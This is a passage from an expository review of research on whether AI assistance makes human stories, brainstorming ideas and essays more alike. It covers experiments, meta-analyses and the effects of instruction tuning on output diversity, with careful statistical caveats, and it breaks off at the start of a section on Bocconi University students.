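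Doshi and Hauser published their data and code, so others can check the original calculation. Liu and Shu's reanalysis matched it on the ordinary measure, so the finding looks sound for writers who receive similar ideas. Wan and Kalman's rerun is a reason not to assume it applies to every kind of AI help.

### A dilemma for writers

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Writers who find that AI ideas improve their stories have a reason to use such ideas more. As more writers do so, stories become more alike.

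Suppose ten writers publish in the same magazine. A story is worth 5 points to its writer without AI and 6 with it. But each writer who uses AI makes the magazine a little more monotonous, which loses subscribers and takes 0.2 points from each of the ten writers. The table shows what one writer gets, depending on what the other nine do.

| Other writers using AI | Payoff without AI | Payoff with AI |
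|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

In every row, a writer gets 0.8 more points by using AI. But each writer gets 4.0 points if all ten use it, compared with 5.0 if none do.

In this example, the dilemma arises only when each AI user takes between 0.1 and 1 point from every writer. If the loss is smaller, universal use does no net harm. At 0.05 points, for instance, ten users would get 5.5 each, and everyone would be better off with AI. If the loss is more than 1 point, nobody would want to use AI.

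Doshi and Hauser measured how much individual stories improved and how much more alike they became, but not whether the similarity harms anyone. Their readers never compared a collection of assisted stories with a collection of unaided ones. The social dilemma is therefore a plausible extension of their results that the experiment didn't test.

### When identical work shares a reward

In the magazine example, the monotony harms everyone equally, including a writer who avoids AI. In many markets, that writer would instead benefit, because readers tired of similar stories would look for a different one. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models this pressure to be different mathematically. In his model, producers use AI to make something, and those who make the same thing share its value.

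In his simplest example, two producers each choose between an output worth 3 and an output worth 2. Without competition, both would choose the better one. If they have to split the value when they choose the same output, they get only 1.5 each, and either could get 2 by switching. But if both switch, they get 1 each. The solution is for each to choose at random, with the right odds.

If the other producer picks the better output with probability *p*, a producer who also picks it gets 3 × (1 − *p*/2) on average, and one who picks the other output gets 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8. When both producers pick the better output with that probability, neither can gain by changing the odds, so this is an *equilibrium*.

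| How often each picks the better output | Chance of identical outputs | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 1.5 |
| 80% (equilibrium) | 68% | 1.8 |
| 60% (best for the pair) | 52% | 1.9 |

Competition has made the outputs more varied, but less varied than would be best for the two producers together. If both picked the better output 60% of the time, it would bring 2.1 on average and the other output only 1.6, so each would be tempted to pick the better one more often. Doing so takes value from the other producer, a loss that the one who switches has no reason to count.

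Raghavan proves that these results hold more generally in his model. More competitors or a harsher penalty for duplication increase variety, but never beyond what is best for the group. The total value in equilibrium is always at least half the maximum. Competition therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the gap between private and collective interest that worries Doshi and Hauser.

The model assumes that users can make an AI's answers more or less spread out, but can't change which answers it ranks above others. Raghavan also ran simulations that don't need this assumption, using the word game Scattergories. Players name something in a category that starts with a given letter, and score less if someone else gives the same answer. For a lone player, the language model Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama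 3.1 because it had a wider range of valid answers. The tool that most improves one person's work may thus be a poor choice for a group whose members need to produce different work.

### What a rubric rewards

Grading with a rubric is closer to the magazine than to Raghavan's market, because students don't lose marks when a classmate makes the same point. If a rubric gives three marks for a point about air quality and two for one about shop takings, all thirty students can write about air quality and get three marks each. The repetition makes the class discussion worse, but grades don't measure that. This matches the case without competition in Raghavan's model, where everyone picks the output with the highest value. If graders also mark down unusual answers, students have even more reason to conform.

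Grading on a curve makes students compete to be better rather than different, since two students with the same excellent essay would both finish ahead of the rest. To create the pressure to be different in Raghavan's model, a teacher would have to give more credit for a good point when few classmates make it.

Nathanael Jo and Raghavan tested how such rewards affect people in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one study, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants were told to aim for an A in a writing class or a similar standard of quality, depending on the task, and earned a bonus if their work scored well on a rubric. The other half competed to stand out, and only the most original entries earned bonuses. Within each half, the researchers randomly chose who could chat freely with OpenAI's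 GPT-5 mini while writing.

Among the people with AI, those who competed on originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. Their stories were also more varied on most measures, but those differences could be due to chance. Even when rewarded for originality, AI users produced less varied work than people writing alone. Their work also scored somewhat lower on technical quality, so students who aim for originality under an ordinary rubric may lose marks for it.

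## Brainstorming with ChatGPT

Doshi and Hauser gave writers AI ideas as a starting point for a story. In brainstorming, the ideas are the finished product, and ten copies of the same suggestion count as one idea. A loss of variety could therefore do more harm here than it does among short stories.

### ChatGPT against a deck of cards

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt. The cards contain hints, such as "Turn it upside down", that can apply to almost any creative problem. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an early model.

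The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33, about a third of them students. Everyone did four eight-minute tasks, two with ChatGPT and two with the cards, in random order. They had to suggest improvements to a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle, and to imagine what would happen if fog hid everything but people's feet or if gravity became very weak. The researchers asked for as many ideas as possible, preferably ones nobody else would think of.

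| Average | ChatGPT | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 8.39 | 7.32 |
| Categories of idea covered | 8.58 | 6.77 |
| Distance from the same person's other ideas | 0.65 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Distance from the average of everyone's ideas | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Ideas that nobody else had | 0.74 | 0.97 (not significant) |

With ChatGPT, people had about one more idea and covered more categories, and each person's ideas differed from one another as much as they did without it. But their ideas were closer to the whole group's average. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is 0.00 to 0.07, so the true effect could be negligible.

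Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar suggestions, rather than trapping individuals in a narrow line of thought. People can see when their own list becomes repetitive and do something about it. One participant complained about ChatGPT's repeats: "When I want more, I want different more." But participants couldn't see each other's lists, so they couldn't notice when those overlapped.

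The cards also gave everyone the same small set of hints, which the researchers had thought might make ideas even more alike. They suggest this didn't happen because people have to interpret the cards. Two people who draw "Turn it upside down" while thinking about a jigsaw puzzle still have to work out what to turn over, whereas they can copy a suggestion from ChatGPT straight onto their list. Participants also felt less responsible for the ideas they had with ChatGPT, taking 48% of the credit on average, against 64% with the cards.

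The experiment had no group that worked without a tool. The cards are meant to push people in odd directions, so they may have made ideas more varied than usual. If so, ChatGPT's effect would be smaller when compared with unaided thinking. The ChatGPT ideas were also longer, at 8.25 content words against 6.46, and Liu and Shu's work on embeddings shows that length alone can make texts look more alike with some encoders. Nobody rated the ideas for quality, so the experiment can't show whether the convergence came with better ideas.

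### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

Lee and Chung (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, ran a larger set of experiments that did include quality ratings. They asked people to solve everyday and business problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenager, making a toy or finding a new use for unused things. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, search the web or work without help.

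Each participant submitted one idea. Outside evaluators rated its originality and its appropriateness (whether it was practical, effective and useful). The creativity score is the average of the two. Ideas from people with ChatGPT scored higher than those from either comparison group. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced all the main results, with gains of 0.32 to 1.88 SD. According to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, Lee and Chung themselves concluded that ChatGPT was good at incremental improvements but did not produce radically new ideas.

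Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, accept that ChatGPT improved the average idea, but they reanalysed the same data to see how much the ideas differed across participants. They used a Google tool to turn each idea into an embedding, then compared how similar the ideas were in each condition. ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, the pattern held when the researchers measured similarity in other ways.

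If ChatGPT had no effect, about two of the 45 comparisons would be significant by chance, so luck can't plausibly explain 37 significant results. But these results aren't independent, because the comparisons come from five experiments and reuse the same ideas. An unusual group of participants could affect several at once.

In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle", and 94% of the ChatGPT ideas overlapped with another idea in the set, according to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Among people who relied on their own ideas and web searches, every idea was unique.

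The 94% figure counts every idea that has at least one match, so it doesn't mean that nearly everyone had the same idea. If thirty people came up with fifteen different toys, two people for each, the overlap would be 100%. The share of unique ideas also tends to fall as a group grows. The repeated name is better evidence of ChatGPT's influence. Nine people are very unlikely to have invented "Build-a-Breeze Castle" separately, so they must have taken it from ChatGPT.

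The repetition matters because a brainstorming group usually needs only a few excellent ideas and can discard the rest. Suppose twenty people each submit a different idea, and each idea has a 5% chance of being excellent. The chance of at least one excellent idea is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If AI doubles each idea's chance to 10%, but the twenty submissions contain only five different ideas, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even though the average idea is better. With ten different ideas, it would be 65%, about the same as without AI. In this example, better ideas make up for the repetition only if at least ten of the twenty submissions are different.

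Ideas may converge partly because people give ChatGPT similar requests. Knowledge at Wharton reports that participants often did so, and that the researchers recommend varying the requests, starting from human ideas and trying several models. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, 31 of 36 people simply pasted the task into ChatGPT. Those who made more inventive requests, such as giving it a role, did not produce measurably more varied ideas. The comparison is weak because it involves so few people, but it is a reason to doubt that just any unusual request makes ideas more varied.

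A newer or different model will not necessarily help. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but far less varied than people's. Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026) describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which the answers of 22 chatbots were more alike than those of 102 people.

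One of the five brainstorming experiments showed no clear loss of diversity. The researchers suggest the task was so narrow that answers had little room to differ even without AI. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

### Averages across many experiments

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of separate studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Generative AI and Creativity*, by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Most of those studies compare the work of AI alone with the work of people, which leaves far fewer that can show what happens when people get help from AI.

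| Effect of AI help | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Experiments | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On creative performance | +0.27 SD | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 | 12 |
| On diversity | −0.86 SD | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 | 4 |

The average loss of diversity looks three times as large as the average gain in creativity, but the two averages come mostly from different experiments. Only three of the studies the paper lists contribute to both. Lee and Chung's data supply six of the 21 creativity results but none of the diversity results. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether the experiments with the biggest gains in creativity also had the biggest losses of diversity, as a tradeoff would predict.

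One of the four diversity studies, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, also seems out of place. Its title suggests that it compared stories by people with stories by AI. Holzner and colleagues list it with 59 participants and 60 models, and include it in their comparison of people against AI but not in their analysis of assisted creativity. If the models wrote their stories without human involvement, the study provides little evidence about people who get help from AI.

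This matters for students in particular because, among academic participants, AI help had almost no average effect on creativity (−0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.37), while diversity fell by 1.26 SD. But the diversity figure comes from only two experiments, including the one with 60 models. The apparent benefit for laypeople (0.65 SD) has a similar weakness, since six of the seven results come from Lee and Chung.

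The effects also vary widely between experiments. For both creativity and diversity, an estimated 94% or so of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (*I²*). The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.57 for creativity and 0.56 for diversity. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI help would lower creativity in roughly three settings out of ten and raise diversity in about one out of sixteen. The figure for diversity is especially rough because six experiments are too few to estimate the spread well.

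A newer meta-analysis has more evidence on diversity and finds a smaller loss. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies. A conference version of the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average loss at 0.33 SD, less than half the earlier estimate. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not explain the effect.

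The newer average is the better guide because it draws on many more studies, but the effect varies widely between tasks. Dolan explains that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in *divergent thinking* tasks, which allow almost any answer, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip.

This seems to conflict with the explanation that the one experiment without a clear loss was too narrow, but both could be right. If a task is very open, people may have plenty of ideas and little need for the chatbot's. If it is very narrow, they will give similar answers anyway. AI would then have the most influence on tasks between these extremes, which include many essay questions. None of these experiments tested this directly.

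### After the chatbot is gone

If people pick up ideas or habits from a chatbot, their work might stay more alike after they stop using it. Testing this requires a second round in which everyone works without the chatbot.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 online participants for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a bottle. Participants worked in three two-minute rounds. One group saw seven uses written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another saw seven strategies for thinking of uses. These followed SCAMPER, an existing brainstorming checklist with steps such as combining things or removing a part. A third group had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before working alone on a new object.

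While the help was available, it made no clear difference to originality or to how varied each group's ideas were, apparently because people preferred their own ideas and made little use of the AI's. The uses that GPT-4o suggested scored about half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. Each person also saw a random seven suggestions from a pool of twenty, so not everyone had the same ones.

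In the final round, however, people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike as a group than those of people who had never had help. The list of ready-made ideas had no significant lasting effect. It makes sense that a strategy lasts longer, since someone who moves from a tyre to a bottle can still use "combine it with something else" but gets little help from a use for a tyre. The result is still surprising if we expect coaching to be safer than answers.

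The convergence may have little to do with AI, though. Students who all followed the same checklist from a teacher might have converged in the same way. Testing this would have required a group that got its strategies from a person. The statistical evidence is also less firm than the number of ideas, 9,457, suggests. Kumar and colleagues measured group diversity by drawing seven ideas at random, 150 times, and comparing the distances. More draws give a steadier estimate for these participants but don't add new ones.

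That study's final round came about a minute after the help ended. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for a month, randomly assigning them to work with or without ChatGPT (GPT-4). On each day of the first week, the students listed uses for an object and proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on day 1, one group had ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked alone again on days 7 and 30.

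During the five days when one group used ChatGPT, raters who did not know who had used it gave that group higher scores. On day 6, for instance, its product proposals averaged 3.76 for creativity, against 2.95 for the others. Novelty scores for the lists of ideas differed much more, 39.84 to 14.80, but Liu and colleagues added up the scores of all the ideas on a list, so longer lists score higher even if each idea is no more novel.

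The similarity of the students' lists changed as follows.

| Day | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6, last day with ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the convergence disappeared as soon as the students stopped using ChatGPT. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 over the five days with ChatGPT, then fell to 0.03 on day 7 and was 0.06 on day 30. If a habit were fading, the gap should have been smaller on day 30 than on day 7. The increase may be noise, or the last object, a sponge, may have suited whatever the students had learned. For the product proposals, which were not repeated on day 30, the gap on day 7 was only 0.02.

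Liu and colleagues report that the gap on day 30 was highly significant. But if their test counted every pair of students as a separate observation, it greatly overstated the certainty of the result, because the study had only 61 students.

They also conclude that creativity returned to normal once ChatGPT was no longer available. That is roughly right, but the former users remained slightly ahead on many measures. On day 7 their product proposals scored significantly higher for usefulness, and one of the paper's tables shows a significant lead in novelty on day 30, though another gives nearly equal scores. The study is too small to rule out a modest lasting benefit or to establish a lasting loss of variety.

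de Rooij and Biskjaer also find signs that convergence outlasts the tool when they combine the studies that retested people. According to Dolan, they call this evidence preliminary because few such studies exist. Lists of uses for a sponge are also a long way from coursework, so the unaided essays that students at Middlebury College wrote a week later are a more relevant test.

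## Essays co-written with a language model

In the experiments on stories and brainstorming, AI mainly supplied ideas. Autocomplete tools also supply sentences, which a writer can accept by pressing a key. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested how these tools affect short opinion essays, a task close to ordinary schoolwork.

### Alone, with GPT-3 and with InstructGPT

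The researchers hired 38 people through the freelance website Upwork, all native English speakers with experience of writing or copy-editing. In each session, a participant wrote three essays of about 300 words, each on a different question from a New York Times series for students, such as "Should College Athletes Be Paid?" They wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. Participants completed one to three sessions each and produced 300 essays in total, with ten for each of the ten questions under each condition.

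Both models came from OpenAI. The GPT-3 version was a *base model*, which had completed only the first stage of training. InstructGPT had also gone through instruction tuning, including training on people's feedback. When writers pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could tell whether the writer or the model had supplied each character.

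People used InstructGPT and GPT-3 about equally. They asked for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time. InstructGPT wrote 32% of the characters in its essays and GPT-3 wrote 36%. If the InstructGPT essays were more alike, it wasn't because people relied on that model more.

To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another OpenAI model reduce each essay to a list of about seven key points. They measured similarity with *ROUGE-L* and *BERTScore*. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. "Cars pollute the town" and "cars clog the town" share three words out of four, so they score 0.75. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so synonyms can also count as matches. An essay's score is its average similarity to the other nine essays on the same question in the same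 condition. The researchers also grouped near-identical key points and calculated the number of distinct points as a share of the total.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (ROUGE-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of whole essays (ROUGE-L) | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of whole essays (BERTScore) | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Five-word sequences that are distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
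| Key points that are distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more similar to each other than those in either of the other groups. Key-point similarity was only about 8% higher than in unaided writing, but the share of redundant key points (last row) gives a better idea of the difference. It was about 6% when writers worked alone and about 12% with InstructGPT. These shares depend on how alike two points must be to count as the same, but the InstructGPT essays had the fewest distinct points at all four cut-offs the researchers tried.

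Text length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the essays averaged 376 words without AI and 368 with InstructGPT. But the significance tests for similarity overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat overlapping scores as independent. The test for distinct key points avoids this problem by reshuffling whole essays between conditions a thousand times and counting how often a gap this large appears by chance. Neither test accounts for the same 38 people having written all the essays.

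Essays written with GPT-3 were slightly more alike than unaided ones on most measures, but not significantly so, and a small effect remains possible. The direct comparison between the two models was significant, and it matters more for the claim that tuning made the difference.

### The model's sentences and the writers' own

The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate InstructGPT's text from the text people typed. Common five-word phrases made up a larger share of InstructGPT's text, while the phrases people typed were about as varied as those in unaided essays. Many of the repeated phrases came from the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", which appeared 11 times.

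The researchers then did the same for ideas, matching each key point to the sentence it most resembled and crediting it to the writer or the model, whichever had produced most of that sentence. In a typical essay, the model supplied about 40% of the key points. InstructGPT's points were more alike than GPT-3's, but the writers' own points were about equally alike whichever model they used. The increase in similarity therefore came mainly from text that the model supplied and the writers kept.

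The evidence about ideas is weaker than the evidence about phrases, because it compares people using one model with people using another. Padmakumar and He did not compare the writers' own points with those in unaided essays, because an essay written with AI contains only some of the points its writer would have made alone. If both models influenced people's thinking equally, the comparison would not show it.

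The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment typed every word themselves, and their stories still became more alike. This is compatible with Padmakumar and He's result, because people who can't paste a suggestion may borrow its idea, while people who can insert a sentence with one key have less reason to rework it. Padmakumar and He studied experienced writers in a single sitting, and they warn that their result may not hold for students learning to write or for repeated use.

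The study can't show a tradeoff, because the researchers checked quality by rating only ten essays from each condition, one per question. The averages for unaided, GPT-3 and InstructGPT essays were 4.30, 4.15 and 4.10 for relevance; 4.00, 4.10 and 4.00 for grammar; and 3.95, 3.85 and 3.80 for depth of discussion. None of the differences was significant, but ten essays per group are too few to rule out a useful gain or a real loss. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7, for instance, the margin of error on a difference would be about 0.6. Still, the ratings give no sign that the InstructGPT essays were more alike because they were more competent.

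### How tuning can narrow a model's answers

A base model learns to produce each continuation of a text roughly as often as it appears in the training data. Tuning with feedback instead rewards the answers people prefer, and even a mild preference can make one answer dominate.

Suppose a base model is continuing an essay about the most important school subject, and it picks maths 40% of the time, reading 30%, history 20% and art 10%. The chance that two students get the same subject is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. If raters like the maths answers best, and training makes maths four times as likely relative to each of the others, the shares become about 73%, 14%, 9% and 5%. The chance of a match rises to 56%, even though no rater thought the other subjects were bad answers.

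Padmakumar and He found this narrowing in the suggestions themselves. The five continuations that InstructGPT offered at once had an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. When each model wrote whole essays without a person, InstructGPT's essays were again more alike than GPT-3's.

Two commercial models may differ in more than their tuning, so researchers have since looked for cleaner comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Across 13 versions and 15 tasks, the same tuning method had different effects with different training data, so they mainly blame the data. They also found that the loss lay in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and did not come from having the model write out its reasoning before answering.

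Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*. A language model processes text through a stack of *layers*, each with its own weights. The researchers took tuned models from three families and returned some layers to their weights from before tuning. In creative writing, open-ended questions and reasoning problems, the models' answers became much more varied while their quality stayed high. Only the weights had changed, so tuning must have caused some of the narrowing in the models' answers.

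Making models larger does not seem to solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models give more varied answers but also lose more variety in instruction tuning. It proposes a different training method, meant to keep the base model's variety while adding the benefits of tuning.

Tuning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the chance that two of a model's outputs match with the chance that two of the texts it is trained to imitate match. In all its experiments, training on more of those texts brought the variety of the model's output closer to that of the texts. The result covers only training on examples, which is one part of how companies build a chatbot. If the examples all resemble a tidy five-paragraph essay, the model will learn to write that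 way too.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares the range of models' answers with the range in their available training data. One example is a model that writes only positive reviews of books that readers disagreed about. A narrower range also has benefits, since models more often write efficient code.

### Similar answers within and across models

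In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested how similar different models' answers are. They chose 100 requests that people had sent to a chatbot and that had no single right answer, then collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, using settings that allowed a lot of randomness.

Answers from the same model to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases shared phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar training data or train on text from other companies' models, but they couldn't check this because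 much of the training is secret.

These figures overstate how often models express the same idea. The lowest average similarity between models is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. But in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how thoroughly the models' answers mix. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the count would be one if each model gave a distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had answered. The models therefore overlap but remain partly distinct, so using several chatbots should add some variety.

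Schaeffer and colleagues also tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, close to the earlier result, so the 2025–26 models were not noticeably more varied on this measure. The comparison is approximate because the earlier study used different requests.

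Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, so Wenger and Kenett's comparison of chatbots with people is better evidence that models' answers vary less than people's.

Rewording a request can make a model's answers somewhat less alike. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to act as a poet known for startling images. The most effective ones reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

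Training may also favour common answers because of how it scores them. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each example. They tested *reward models*, the programs that score answers during tuning. These programs matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. Tuning a chatbot with such scores may discourage answers that some people like very much.

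### Indian and American writers

When many people accept a model's usual answer, the writing changes most for those who would have written something else. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each participant had lived in only one country.

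Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, a public figure they admired and a festival or holiday, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Each text had to be at least 50 words long. The researchers randomly assigned 65 people to get autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The others, 24 Indians and 29 Americans, wrote without suggestions.

AI made the essays more alike within each country, by 0.26 SD among Indians and 0.33 SD among Americans. Similarity between Indians' and Americans' essays rose more, from 0.48 to 0.54, or 0.44 SD. A simple program predicted the writer's country from an essay's embedding with 90.6% accuracy without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people with AI were Indian.

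Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from India and the US with unaided essays from the other country to see which group's writing had moved towards the other's. Essays by Indians with AI were 0.22 SD more similar to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were. Americans with AI also wrote more like unaided Indians, but by only 0.12 SD. Both effects are small, and they differ by only 0.10 SD.

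The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is. In the comparison between countries, the researchers treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays. The direction of the change is still plausible because several other results are consistent with it.

The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Three Indian participants with AI suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, while none without AI did. That is too few people to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choice, and most participants kept typing without accepting them. But when participants with AI wrote about Indian subjects, their descriptions were often more generic. One unaided essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI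 also mentioned lamps, but gave much of its space to family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries, and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant. But without AI, Indians repeated words more within each essay than Americans did, and with AI this difference disappeared. Each Indian writer's vocabulary became more varied, even as the two countries' styles became more alike.

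Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that AI helped Americans more, but Americans showed a larger benefit only when the researchers divided words per second by the number of suggestions a person had accepted. Average writing time fell by 35% among Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% among Americans, from 232 to 161. The difference between these reductions was not significant, and Indians' gain in words per second was, if anything, larger.

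This measure gives lower scores to people who accept more suggestions. If two people write 0.3 words per second with or without AI, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, their scores are 0.10 and 0.05. The first person appears to benefit twice as much, though neither writes any faster with AI. Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans, and AI wrote 53% of their text on average, compared with 42% for Americans. They also edited suggestions slightly more often. Indians therefore relied on the tool more and may have found its suggestions less suitable, but they saved at least as much time as Americans.

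Nobody rated the quality of the essays, so this experiment can't test the tradeoff either. It does show that if an AI moves one group of students towards another group's habits, the first group loses more of what made its writing recognisable. An average across all essays could hide that difference.

### The essays in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is best known for its recordings of brain activity, but it also analysed the essays its participants wrote. The study had three groups of 18 people. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants came from five universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for each essay. In each of three sessions, they chose one of three questions from the SAT, a US college admissions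 test.

Participants in this study could ask ChatGPT for anything, unlike those in the autocomplete studies, and their most common request was to write an essay. The study is therefore closer to delegation.

Kosmyna and colleagues report that the ChatGPT essays were more alike, but the size of the difference is hard to judge. They show the similarity of the essays in each group as a heat map and describe the ChatGPT pattern as more "rippled". People chose their own questions, so one group's essays could be more alike because more of its members picked the same ones. The unaided essays were also shorter, at least in the first session, and length can affect similarity scores.

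A separate analysis used a language model to turn each essay into a map of linked ideas, such as "art" and "literature". Among essays on the same question, the same links recurred most often in those written with ChatGPT and least often in those written unaided. The search group shared many links with the ChatGPT group, which suggests that using the same outside sources can make essays more alike even without a chatbot.

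The researchers also had an AI answer each question and measured how far the participants' essays were from its answer. On average, the ChatGPT essays were no closer to it than the unaided ones, and the search group's were furthest away. If ChatGPT users had mostly adopted a standard AI answer, their essays should have been closest. The test is weaker because the AI answers came from Meta's Llama 4, while the participants had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the evidence of overlap between companies' models suggests it should still have picked up some resemblance.

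In a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and their essays contained phrases from the earlier ChatGPT sessions. The chatbot may have had a lasting influence on their writing, or they may just have remembered their own essays, since they were writing on questions they had already answered.

Two English teachers scored the essays without knowing about the groups. They described some as almost perfect in language and structure but "soulless", with standard ideas and little personal insight. They generally gave these essays high marks for language and lower ones for content and uniqueness. These essays would have scored higher under a rubric with more weight on structure, and the study might then have found a quality gain alongside a loss of variety.

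Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Comment on* that the study would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of its comparisons within a single question use only two to four essays per group. They also point out that a chart of how much people's essays changed between sessions includes a switch from no tools to the search engine, which no participant made. The study doesn't make clear whether the researchers corrected for running so many tests, and it includes little systematic comparison of essay quality.

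On their website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann call their conclusions preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other tasks or models. The InstructGPT experiment is stronger evidence about similarity, even though its models are older, because it compared essays on the same questions, reported figures for each condition, and traced the repeated material to its source.

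## Business recommendations by students at Bocconi University

In most of the essay experiments, researchers measured how similar the texts were but did little to measure their quality. Asirvatham and colleagues measured both on the same answers, written by 1,053 students in their own classrooms at Bocconi University in Milan. Students with ChatGPT scored much higher, and on average their ideas were no more similar to other students' ideas. A short lesson in causal reasoning made ideas more varied but didn't raise scores.

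### The case and the four groups

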